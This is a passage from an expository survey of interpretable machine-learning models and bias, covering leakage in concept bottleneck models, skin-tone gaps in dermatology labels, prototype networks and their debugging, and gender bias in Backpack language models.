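If an analyst deletes "a blouse", retraining can recover the same information from the other two concepts, because 5 × stove − 5 × oven = g. With 512 numbers, retraining can do this whenever at least 512 concepts remain whose scores are not combinations of one another. The least sparse model that Tong and colleagues trained used 804 concepts on average, so deleting 50 need not destroy any information. In practice, the training penalty on weights discourages elaborate combinations, so a model recovers less than it could.

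Leakage undermines the claim that a named concept is responsible for a bias. The contribution of "a stove" is still exactly its weight times its score, and changing the score still changes the prediction accordingly. But the score partly reflects the person at the stove. An analyst can correctly identify which score contributes to a disparity and still be wrong about what that score represents. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

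Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) argued in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage is widespread. Margeloiu and colleagues had already observed it in jointly trained models, where the final task can distort the concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that it also happens when the first stage is fully trained before the task is introduced. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining picture, so they should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither a 9 nor a 1 is a 4, but a 9 looks more like one, and the scores preserve that difference.

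Leakage also distorts the apparent importance of concepts. In another experiment, the right answer depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the researchers gave the model labels for only two of them. The true values of those two allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for them also contained information about the third concept. This made one of the labelled concepts appear more important in the final stage than it really was.

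### Measuring what a score gives away

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much a concept's score reveals about the class with how much the true concept reveals:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here y is the class, ĉᵢ is the model's score and cᵢ is the concept's true value. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class in bits, and I is the number of bits by which knowing ĉᵢ or cᵢ reduces it. Suppose two classes are equally common, so H(y) is 1. If knowing the concept's true value lets a person guess the class correctly 60% of the time, it removes 0.03 bits of uncertainty. If knowing the model's score lets them guess correctly 80% of the time, it removes 0.28 bits, and the leakage is 0.25.

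An auditor could replace y with gender to measure how much more information about gender the score for "a stove" contains than the actual presence of a stove does. This would separate leakage from ordinary proxies. ImSitu's labels name some of the objects in each picture, so the test seems feasible for at least some of Tong and colleagues' concepts.

High accuracy does not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models that identified both the concepts and the class perfectly in pictures of simple 3D shapes. When the researchers replaced the models' concept scores with the true values, one model stayed just as accurate, but the other fell 67 percentage points below the accuracy that the true concepts allow because it had relied on extra information in the scores. Across eight datasets, the correlation between their leakage measure and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49,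 for images of skin lesions, to 0.84.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure how much all the scores together reveal about the class beyond what the true concepts already reveal. This captures information spread across many concepts but cannot show which concept carries it. They tested the measure mainly on artificial data, where they controlled the leakage. Its estimates generally fell when the leakage did, though a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

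A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept model had an average leakage of 0.052, while a design called ECBM had only 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so its class predictions did not require extra information in the concept scores.

One remedy is to reduce each score to a yes or no. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found almost no leakage in models that do this. On birds, with a rich set of concepts, these models were about as accurate as a plain network. On PartImageNet, which has 40 concepts for 158 classes, their accuracy was only 9% to 10%, compared with 71% to 75% for models with graded scores. A classifier that used the true concepts was only about 12% accurate. Most of the graded models' accuracy must therefore come from information that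 the concepts' names don't describe, even though these models scored the concepts with at least 98% accuracy.

Alshami and colleagues also estimated which pixels each score depended on. By one common method, only 26% to 40% of the evidence for a bird's feature lay in the part of the picture showing that feature, compared with 6% or 7% for small parts of everyday objects. Another method gave 53% to 68% for the birds, so the exact share is uncertain. If a score for "a necktie" depends on pixels outside the necktie, those pixels may well include the wearer's face.

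### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model restricted to the true values of the other concepts may be unable to recognise a reptile. It must either use information outside the named concepts or make more errors.

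Espinosa Zarlenga proposes that leakage is benign when the unnamed information supplies what the list of concepts lacks, and when the information each concept carries about the class stays in a part of the representation that a user can find and change. To encourage this, training also minimises the model's error when all the concepts are set to their true values.

The test used bird photographs with only 22 labelled concepts. A model without leakage was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers was 73.3% accurate, scored the concepts almost as well, and improved when users corrected them. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models and found that 4.3 were the same on average. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0.

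These results are good evidence that users can correct a model despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the named concepts explain its predictions. The unnamed numbers added 26 points of accuracy even though they hardly appeared among the five largest weights, and in the "frying" photograph many small terms were enough to change the answer. For anyone tracing a gender disparity, the main concern is that leakage may help models learn shortcuts that make them unfair. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this possibility but sets it aside because it applies to neural networks in general.

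The proposal would still improve on hidden leakage. If the unnamed information is in a separate part of a linear final layer, an analyst can calculate that part's share of the gap between two groups and report it as unexplained, as with the neural remainder in findr. The shares assigned to named concepts would be trustworthy only if the concept scores contained no extra information about gender. The conditions for benign leakage do not guarantee this, because a concept's score could repeat information about gender that the unnamed part contains.

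### What did reduce the bias

Tong and colleagues had more success with two methods that do not single out gendered concepts. The first is a top-k filter, which keeps the k highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero. In the two-number example above, 5 × stove − 5 × oven no longer recovers gender if the filter has set the score for "an oven" to zero. The filter needs no gender labels, so it might also reduce biases that nobody has measured.

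Filtering also makes better use of a short list of concepts than the usual penalty on weights. With 30 concepts per image, the filtered model was 37.5% accurate, compared with about 12% for a penalised model that averaged 31 contributions. *AnyBottle* (2026) keeps the list short by adding concepts one at a time, each chosen because it best explains the current model's failures. It uses fewer concepts than earlier label-free methods and stays close to the accuracy of an opaque model. Short lists may also limit leakage, because a model with fewer concepts than the embedding has numbers could not reconstruct the whole embedding.

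The second method, adversarial debiasing, adds another network that learns to predict gender from the classifier's output. Training rewards the classifier for recognising the action and for making the other network's predictions less accurate.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Plain network, debiased | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Concept model, penalised weights | 41.51% | 8.19% |
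| Concept model, penalised weights, debiased | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Concept model, top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Concept model, top-k filter, debiased | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The best version has 28% less bias amplification than the plain network but is 1.4 points less accurate. Of the 2.39-point reduction in bias amplification, 0.84 points came from switching to filtered concepts and 1.55 from adversarial debiasing. Debiasing reduced the plain network's bias amplification by almost as much, 1.47 points, so most of the improvement came from a method that works without named concepts. The filtered model in the table must keep far more than 30 concepts per image, since its accuracy is well above 37.5%, which makes it harder to interpret.

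In principle, the concepts can at least show what the debiasing changed. For "frying", clearly relevant concepts contributed more after debiasing, while "a kitchen timer", which fits "cooking" equally well, contributed less. But some of the largest weight changes involved concepts unrelated to frying, so explaining the correction through named concepts has the same weakness as explaining the original bias that way.

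### Redness on dark skin

A concept's score can also be biased because the people who labelled the concept were less likely to see it in one group. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a set of photographs of skin diseases that dermatologists labelled with clinical concepts. After removing near-duplicates, they had 2,217 images, of which 1,176 showed light skin and 242 dark skin.

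The comparison used images of the same disease, so that differences in which diseases each group had would not affect the result. The odds that an image had the label "erythema", or redness, were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. If half of the light-skin images of a disease had the label, about 15% of the dark-skin images would have it. Labels for darkened and lightened patches were more common on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Labels for raised bumps and scaling, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

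Li and colleagues then trained a concept model on these labels without giving it anyone's skin type. On new images, its odds ratio for redness was 0.25. When they converted its scores to yes or no, the ratio was 0.17, the same as in the labels. Yes-or-no scores, which nearly eliminate leakage, therefore did not remove this bias.

The likely cause is that redness is harder to see on dark skin, especially in a photograph. But some of the differences may be real, particularly for darkened patches, which are more common after inflammation in darker skin. Li and colleagues tried to find out whether the difference in redness was real by using a second set of descriptions by dermatologists, but only 109 images were usable and the result was inconclusive. Those dermatologists also worked from the same photographs, so they may have missed the same signs.

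Software for finding wrong labels did not reliably find the missing redness labels. Three methods, all using the trained model, searched for images where a dermatologist's description mentioned redness but the SkinCon labels did not, with AUCs of 0.48, 0.63 and 0.65. Simply ranking the images by how often their disease had the redness label gave an AUC of 0.72. If a model has learned not to predict redness on dark skin, its predictions will tend to match labels that wrongly omit it.

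The final layer's weights would not reveal the error, and a clinician who checks the score against the photograph may also miss the redness. Li and colleagues recommend comparing how often each concept is labelled across skin tones within the same disease. This comparison requires skin-type labels but no access to the model. Li and colleagues did not report whether the model's diagnoses also differed by skin tone, so the effect of the missing redness on its final predictions is unknown.

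## Image classifiers that compare a picture with learned examples

The skin-disease model above could use redness only because dermatologists had labelled it, and it inherited the gaps in their labels. Prototype networks need no such labels. They learn which small pieces of their training pictures are typical of each class and classify a new picture by how closely its parts resemble those pieces. An analyst can look at the pieces to see what the model relies on. If one of them shows a branch instead of a bird, the model has probably learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of the object it should recognise.

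Chen, Li and colleagues, among them Cynthia Rudin, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2018).

### From patches to a score

ProtoPNet first runs an ordinary image network, which turns a photograph of a bird into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells, or patches, corresponds to a region of the photograph and consists of a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. For each prototype, the model finds the patch with the closest list and converts the squared distance between them, d², into a similarity:

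similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6.

A linear layer then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the products to get a logit for each species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype of that species, and the wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Suppose that the photograph also had a similarity of 1.2 to a prototype of some other species. With the starting weights, these three prototypes would contribute

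1 × 6.499 + 1 × 4.392 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 10.291

to the logit for "red-bellied woodpecker". The full model has 10 prototypes for each of 200 species, so each logit is a sum of 2,000 such terms.

### Tying prototypes to real pictures

Training has three stages. In the first, the image network and the prototypes learn together while the last layer's weights stay fixed. The training objective pulls at least one patch of each picture towards a prototype of the correct species and pushes the picture's patches away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of the same species. Each prototype is then the network's representation of a piece of a real photograph, which an analyst can look at. In the third stage, the last layer learns its weights, with a penalty that shrinks most of the negative ones towards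 zero.

Chen and colleagues tested the design with six image networks. Accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher than that of the same networks without prototypes. The best single model was 80.2% accurate, and summing the logits of three models raised accuracy to 84.8%.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, gives the usual reasons for calling them interpretable: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the prototypes are meaningful only if training succeeds.

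PIP-Net, a later design, calculates its scores differently. Its prototypes compete at each location in the picture, and the model keeps each prototype's strongest match, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains. The weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class. PIP-Net also has no projection step. Analysts interpret its prototypes by looking at the pictures that match them best.

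### Prototypes in the wrong place

Prototypes often show something other than the object. According to *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations* (2023), they pick up image backgrounds, and a single prototype may match both the head and the wing of a bird. ProtoPNet can automatically discard a prototype if its closest training patches come from many different species, which usually means the prototype shows background. But this check would miss a background typical of one species, such as the sea behind an albatross, which is the kind a classifier can use as a shortcut to identify the species.

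In medical image classifiers, a large share of the prototypes can be irrelevant. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes a PIP-Net model for mammograms in which only 16 of 48 prototypes showed relevant abnormalities. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) reports that 10 of the 21 distinct prototypes in a skin cancer classifier either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype, and that researchers removed nine of those 10. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* reports that prototypes made it easy to spot stray text in X-rays, and that people could correct the model by switching off unwanted prototypes.

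Another option is to keep prototypes on the relevant part of the image during training. *XAI for Skin Cancer Detection with Prototypes and Non-Expert Supervision* (2024) used guidance from people without medical training to keep prototypes inside the lesion's boundary.

### Teaching a model to forget a shortcut

Deleting a bad prototype may not remove the shortcut, as Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues explain in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022). If the rest of the model then retrains, another prototype can learn the same shortcut, just as other concepts made up for the gendered ones that Tong and colleagues deleted. If only the last layer retrains, accuracy usually suffers, because training puts little pressure on a model with a strong shortcut to develop its other prototypes.

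Their method, ProtoPDebug, therefore keeps a list of forbidden patches. For each prototype, a person looks at the training pictures that match it best, with the matching region highlighted, and marks any region that shows something irrelevant. The program cuts out the marked regions and adds them to the list. Retraining then includes a penalty for each class:

penalty = highest similarity between any prototype of the class and any patch forbidden for that class

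The program averages this penalty over all classes. An optional second term keeps prototypes close to patches the person has approved. After retraining, the person inspects the new prototypes, and the cycle repeats until the person finds nothing left to mark.

In the first experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut in a dataset of five bird species by pasting a coloured square onto every training picture of three of the species, using a different colour for each. The test pictures had no squares. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did badly on the test. With one example of each square marked as forbidden, ProtoPDebug did as well as a model trained on clean pictures. An earlier method, which asks people to outline the relevant pixels, did worse even with outlines for every training picture. But ProtoPDebug sometimes learned the water behind the birds, which no one had marked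 as forbidden.

### Branches, sky and sea

For a more realistic test, Bontempelli and colleagues looked for species whose natural backgrounds misled the model. They pasted birds onto the backgrounds of other species and compared models trained with and without backgrounds. They took the 20 species with the largest difference and chose the five worst affected for correction.

The judges were native English speakers without special training, recruited online. In each round, 10 new participants looked at highlighted patches and decided whether each one covered part of the bird or only background. A patch went on the forbidden list if at least 80% of the participants said it covered only background. They took about six seconds per picture and agreed with one another 96% of the time.

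In the first round, prototypes for the yellow-bellied flycatcher and the cliff swallow showed branches, and those for the green violetear, a hummingbird, showed sky. Most of these shortcuts did not return after retraining, but new ones appeared, such as the sea for the black-footed albatross. After a second correction, the participants accepted every prototype.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's identifications of a species that are correct with the share of that species' pictures that the model correctly identifies. A perfect score is 1.

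| Species | F1, original model | F1, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Each species had only about 28 test pictures, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. A prototype in the right place does not guarantee a correct answer. The seaside sparrow's prototypes moved onto the bird like the others, and the share of their strongest activation that fell on the bird rose from 79% to 95%, but the model hardly got better at recognising the species.

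The last experiment used chest X-rays. Earlier research had found that classifiers recognised COVID-19 in these images by marks on the image and by how the image was taken. The training data included 7,390 X-rays without disease and 250 from COVID-19 patients. The test data came from other collections and included 1,147 negative and 597 positive images. The researchers marked the bad prototypes themselves and corrected only obvious errors, such as areas outside the body or on the arms. After three rounds of correction, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

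If the score is an average over the two classes, as in the first experiment, the corrected model was only slightly better than tossing a coin, which would score about 0.49. By the same measure, a model that called every patient positive would score 0.26, which fits the researchers' observation that the original model predicted COVID-19 too often.

Bontempelli and colleagues also switched off projection in these experiments, because it drew prototypes towards the shortcuts and would have disadvantaged the ordinary ProtoPNet. Without projection, a prototype was no longer identical to a piece of any one picture, so the participants judged each one by its closest matches.

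### From shortcuts to groups of people

These experiments show that people can find a shortcut among the prototypes and that retraining can suppress it. None of them compared how a model treated different groups of people. A shortcut may not cause a disparity between groups, and such a disparity can have other causes.

Disparities do occur in ordinary networks for the same medical tasks. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) tested three such networks. With patients divided into three groups by skin tone, the gap in true positive rates was between 10 and 26 percentage points, depending on the network. With six groups, it was between 20 and 35 points, although some of that increase may be due to chance, since smaller groups give noisier rates.

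In a prototype network, the gap between two groups' average logits would split exactly into one share per prototype, as it splits by input in an additive model. Each share is the prototype's weight times the difference between the groups' average similarities to it. Suppose a prototype for "benign" shows plain light skin and has a weight of 0.8. If its average similarity is 3.0 for patients with light skin and 1.0 for patients with dark skin, it raises the average "benign" logit by 0.8 × (3.0 − 1.0) = 1.6 more for light-skinned patients than for dark-skinned patients. If the total gap is 2.0, this prototype accounts for 80% of it. An analyst could forbid the model from using that patch of skin as a prototype, retrain it and count the errors in each group again.

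However, skin tone may be harder to isolate than a coloured square or a line of text, because it affects every patch, including those that show the lesion. A reviewer would probably approve a prototype of a melanoma on light skin because it would look sensible. If melanomas on dark skin match it less well, the model will miss more of them. Calculating the prototype's share of the gap would reveal this difference in similarity, which a reviewer could not see by looking at the prototype.

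### What the network counts as similar

The explanations also depend on the network and the viewer agreeing about which patches are alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this on ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) and found that the network can treat patches as similar when they look different to people, and as different when they look similar.

In one experiment, researchers started with photographs in which the model had correctly matched a bird's head to a head prototype. They then altered parts of each photograph by at most 3% of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice. The model now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, sometimes with a higher similarity than it had given the head. It still named the right species, so a user could not have told from the answer that the explanation was wrong.

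In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen without deliberate tampering when data come from several sources. They compared compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test pictures. A person can hardly tell the versions apart, but the similarities to the learned examples fell sharply for the uncompressed ones, and accuracy fell too. The model had partly learned to recognise compression, while its explanations continued to highlight heads and wings.

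A model could acquire a group disparity in the same way. If one clinic compresses its photographs and treats mostly dark-skinned patients, compression could change the similarities for that group even though every highlighted patch shows a lesion. The contributions would still be exact, but an analyst would see a lesion where the model was responding partly to compression. Leakage causes the same kind of mistake in concept models.

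Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a warning and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Training on altered pictures made the models more robust but less accurate.

### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) deliberately gave bird classifiers meaningless prototypes. They replaced the prototypes of ProtoViT, a newer design, with pieces of car photographs and then briefly adjusted the models. Accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and from 87% to 86% in the two larger models, and from 84.5% to 78% in the smallest.

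Some of the new matches had a visible basis, often colour. Black wings matched black car doors, and blue plumage matched blue paint. A bird's eye matched a headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. With real bird prototypes, a person who sees two wings side by side may assume that the model compared their shape when it compared only their colour, a mistake that the car prototypes make easy to notice.

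Baniecki and Biecek also altered PIP-Net models for skin lesions and bone X-rays so that a small added mark usually changed the diagnosis. The models' explanations often highlighted plausible parts of the image instead of the mark. Looking through all of a model's prototypes would not reveal the alteration either, because none of the pictures used to display them contains the mark.

These manipulations require full access to the model, so they do not show that an honestly trained model gives misleading explanations. They matter more when a company presents its own model to an auditor, because the company has that access. The auditor cannot establish how the model works from good accuracy and sensible-looking prototypes alone.

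Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks offer no stronger guarantee of correctness than black boxes, though prototypes can help visualise what a network has learned. They suggest concept models where security matters, because people label the concepts and would notice an implausible one more easily. They seem right about guarantees, but the bird experiments are evidence that prototypes can help people find faults, since average F1 rose when the models moved away from the backgrounds that ordinary people had marked.

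### Later designs

Several newer methods make prototypes easier to correct. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* searches for many sets of last-layer weights that work almost equally well, so that a user who rejects a prototype can switch to a version of the model that does not use it. In the paper's user study, participants requested the removal of 81 prototypes on average, which took 94 minutes with ProtoPDebug and about two minutes with the new method. The new method lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. ProtoPDebug raised it by 0.8 points on average, but its effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4. The faster method makes it practical to test many removals, which would also help an analyst measure how each prototype affects a group disparity.

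Other researchers have tried to make the prototypes clearer. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues note that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that have no clear meaning. Their method lets a user split such a prototype into separate ones that match the user's understanding. In tests on artificial birds and on photographs of birds, cars and pets, splitting prototypes made them more consistent without lowering accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek also point to work that separates colour from other visual features, which would address the confusion between a wing's colour and its shape.

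*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, combines prototypes with named concepts. Each concept has visual prototypes that serve as evidence for it, so a user can check what the model counts as "a stove" and correct the prototypes if they show the cook instead. The models predict about as well as other concept models. But looking at the prototypes would not rule out leakage in their similarity scores.

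## Gender bias traced to one vector in a small language model

A language model predicts the next word of a text. After "My CEO said that", it often assigns a higher probability to "he" than to "she", and replacing "CEO" with "nurse" makes "she" more likely than "he". The bias therefore seems to come from the profession word. Correcting the bias in that word alone is hard in an ordinary language model, because many layers mix the word with the rest of the text and the same edit can have different effects in different sentences.

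*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network in which each word affects predictions only through a fixed set of vectors (lists of numbers). For many words for professions, one of these vectors favoured the stereotypical pronoun. Removing that vector reduced the bias considerably, but more than half remained.

### Sixteen vectors for every word

Most language models are Transformers, networks whose layers repeatedly combine information from all the words so far. A Backpack contains a Transformer but limits what it does. Each of the 50,257 words and word fragments in the vocabulary has 16 sense vectors, which are the same in every text. The Transformer reads the text and computes only how much weight each sense vector gets. The model then adds up the weighted vectors:

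o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

Here o_i is the model's output at position i, C(x_j)_ℓ is the ℓ-th sense vector of the word x_j, and α_ℓij is that vector's non-negative weight. Multiplying o_i by a fixed matrix gives a logit for every possible next word.

Because this last step is linear, each logit is also a sum with one term per sense vector. An analyst can multiply a sense vector by the matrix once, without any text, to get its score for each word in the vocabulary. In a particular sentence, the vector contributes that score times α to the word's logit. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (Sun and Hewitt, 2023) explains that the context determines only how important a sense is. The context can strengthen or mute the sense but cannot reverse it.

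The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a sense vector of "nurse" scores "she" 4 points above "he". In a sentence where the vector's weight is 0.4, it adds 1.6 to the logarithm, which multiplies the ratio of "she" to "he" by e^1.6, or about 5. Where the weight is 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by about 1.5.

Additive models have no such context-dependent weights, and Hewitt and colleagues expect that a language model without them would be too limited. But the Transformer that computes the weights is opaque, so an analyst can look up every α but cannot see why it has that value.

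The largest English Backpack has 170 million parameters (adjustable numbers), of which 124 million belong to its Transformer. It predicted held-out web text as well as an ordinary Transformer with 124 million parameters but took about 1.4 times as long to run. It was better at predicting the last words of long passages (37.5% correct versus 34.9%) and worse on a grammar test (76.3% versus 81.9%).

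### Reading sense 10

The researchers interpret a sense vector by listing the words to which it gives the highest and lowest scores, because nobody decides in advance what it will represent. For "science", sense 3 gives high scores to "fiction" and "denial", sense 7 to "replication" and "citation", and sense 10 to "settled". Some sense numbers have a similar role for many words, probably because one small network generates the sense vectors of all words. Sense 12, for example, usually gives high scores to related words.

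In these lists, the researchers noticed that sense 10 of many profession words reflected a gender stereotype. For "nurse", it strongly raises "She" and lowers "himself", "His" and "he". For "developer", it lowers "She", "herself" and "her".

Sense 10 does not encode gender for every word. "Science" is one exception, and for "quickly" it favours fragments such as "tering" that mean nothing to a reader. Even for professions, its effects go beyond gender. It raises "professional" most for "nurse", and for "developer" it also lowers "corruption" and "HR". Removing the vector removes these effects too. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026), which adapts Backpacks to other languages, cautions that their senses "are not discrete, interpretable categories".

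### Turning the vector down

To measure the bias, the researchers put 40 professions into 13 sentence openings, such as "My CEO said that", which contained no other clue to the person's gender. They then calculated the bias ratio:

bias ratio = average of max( p(he)/p(she), p(she)/p(he) )

If a model gives "he" a probability of 30% and "she" 10%, the ratio for that sentence is 3. A model that gives both pronouns equal probability scores 1. The measure doesn't show which pronoun is more likely, and a few sentences with very high ratios can dominate the average.

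The researchers compared the Backpack with the ordinary 124-million-parameter Transformer. The Transformer has a single input vector for each word, so they estimated a gender direction by subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", then removed that direction from the profession vectors. For both models, they also tried choosing how much to remove for each profession, using five other sentence openings to find the best amount.

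| Model | Bias ratio | Fall in the excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unmodified | 7.02 | – |
| Transformer, gender direction removed | 6.72 | 5% |
| Transformer, removal tuned per profession | 7.02 | 0% |
| Backpack, unmodified | 4.34 | – |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack, removal tuned per profession | 2.16 | 65% |

Removing sense 10 lowered the unmodified Backpack's bias ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, a 34% reduction. Measured as the distance from the ideal ratio of 1, the reduction was 44%, from 3.34 to 1.88. With tuning, the ratio itself fell by 50%.

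The tuned result is a less reliable guide to how much of the bias comes from sense 10. Suppose that sense 10 of "nurse" favours "she" by 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, while the rest of the sentence favours "he" by 0.5. "She" is then 2.7 times as likely as "he". Removing sense 10 completely makes "he" 1.6 times as likely as "she". Removing two thirds of it brings the ratio to 1, but only because the remaining third offsets the bias from the rest of the sentence.

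The comparison with the Transformer also has limits. Removing one direction from an input vector is a weak correction, because later layers can still recover gender from the rest of the vector. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at this size, and they have no strong hypothesis about why the Backpack was less biased before any correction.

### Where the remaining bias could be

Turning down a sense vector does not change any of the weights, so the logarithm of the pronoun ratio changes by exactly the contribution removed. The Backpack therefore passes the intervention test automatically, like an additive model. The researchers did not retrain the model without sense 10 to see whether other vectors would take over its role in producing the stereotype, as other concepts seem to have done in Tong and colleagues' image classifier.

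Some of the remaining bias may lie in the profession's 15 other senses, in the sense vectors of the surrounding words, or in the weights. One test sentence begins "The mechanic was with the car. Then". Suppose a sense of "car" scores "he" 2 points above "she", and the Transformer gives that sense a weight of 0.5 when the sentence is about a mechanic but 0.1 when it is about a nurse. "Car" then favours "he" by 1.0 in the first sentence and 0.2 in the second, although its sense vector is the same in both. The stereotype about mechanics would be in the Transformer, which is opaque, so no list of a sense's high-scoring words would reveal it.

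An analyst could separate the two sources by running the "nurse" sentence with the weights computed for the "mechanic" sentence. Any remaining difference in pronouns would have to come from the vectors. Hewitt and colleagues did not report such a breakdown.

A later experiment on the same Backpack suggests that editing a few vectors leaves much of the bias in place. In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted a sentence as balanced only if neither pronoun was more than 1.5 times as likely as the other. They selected the vectors automatically rather than by reading them, picking a few that had unusually high weights in simple training sentences such as "The nurse said". Adjusting these vectors without changing the weights α raised the share of balanced test sentences from 9.2% to between 21% and 23%, depending on how much the model's general predictions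 were allowed to worsen.

When a sentence had already referred to the nurse as "she", the edited model was as good as before at continuing with the right pronoun. Retraining all of the Backpack's parameters under the same limits raised the share of balanced sentences by at most 5 points, and slightly lowered it in the stricter tests.

The researchers also tried to correct the bias with MEMIT, a method for editing ordinary Transformers, in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The share of balanced sentences rose by 32 points when they specified which word in each training sentence was the profession, and by 7 points when they didn't. This model differs too much from the Backpack for a direct comparison, but an engineer who already suspects the profession word can evidently reduce the bias considerably without sense vectors.

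### Soldiers, police officers and actors in Chinese

Sun and Hewitt repeated the experiment with a Chinese Backpack of 134 million parameters. Its vocabulary consists of single characters, but most Chinese words for professions have two or more. The word for "soldier", for example, combines a character meaning "man" or "warrior" with one meaning "arms". The researchers therefore looked for the stereotype in the sense vectors of individual characters.

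Their first candidate was sense 3, which seemed to contribute most to the bias when they compared how the senses related to "he" and "she". Reducing it made the model much less biased about "police" but did not work for other words. Removing sense 15 from one character in each word gave more consistent results:

| Profession | Bias ratio, unmodified | Bias ratio, sense 15 removed | Fall in the excess over 1 |
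|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 58.13 | 21.34 | 64% |
| Police officer | 23.62 | 9.47 | 63% |
| Actor | 4.92 | 4.13 | 20% |
| Teacher | 4.69 | 3.65 | 28% |

The reduction was large for the two most biased words and modest for the others. Even after the reduction, the model gave one pronoun about 21 times the probability of the other for a soldier. The researchers were surprised that removing sense 15 from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. The two vectors may have partly cancelled each other out.

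Sun and Hewitt suspect that information about gender remained spread over several senses because their model was too small, or trained too briefly, to collect it in one. The neat result in English may therefore be partly luck. The architecture guarantees that each vector's contribution is exact, but it does not guarantee that training will put a stereotype into a single vector, or into the same one for every profession.

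### Scale and later designs

The English experiment was deliberately simple, with one profession per sentence and a choice between two pronouns. The model was small even for 2023, and Hewitt and colleagues did not know whether Backpacks would remain competitive at larger sizes. In their view, no architecture is inherently interpretable, including the Backpack. They argued that an architecture provides tools, and that how useful a Backpack's tools are depends on how well its sense vectors happen to have specialised for the task.

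Sums of fixed vectors may not be expressive enough for larger Backpacks. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) warn that such sums may be inadequate when the meanings of words interact in more complicated ways. Negation is a common example, since "not" changes the effect of the words around it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a Transformer that recognises the negation can shift weight to other senses, but they say they do not know whether Backpacks are as expressive as Transformers.

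Engineers can transfer a Backpack's corrections to a larger model without building a larger Backpack. In the 2024 experiments, Hewitt and colleagues calculated how editing the small model changed its logits and added the same changes to the logits of GPT-J, an ordinary model 35 times the small model's size. The share of balanced sentences rose by 5 or 6 points from 13.6%. Retraining GPT-J raised the share by 22 points when the researchers allowed the largest loss in general performance, but by less than 3 points under stricter limits. The transfer changes what GPT-J writes but doesn't show which part of the model causes its bias.

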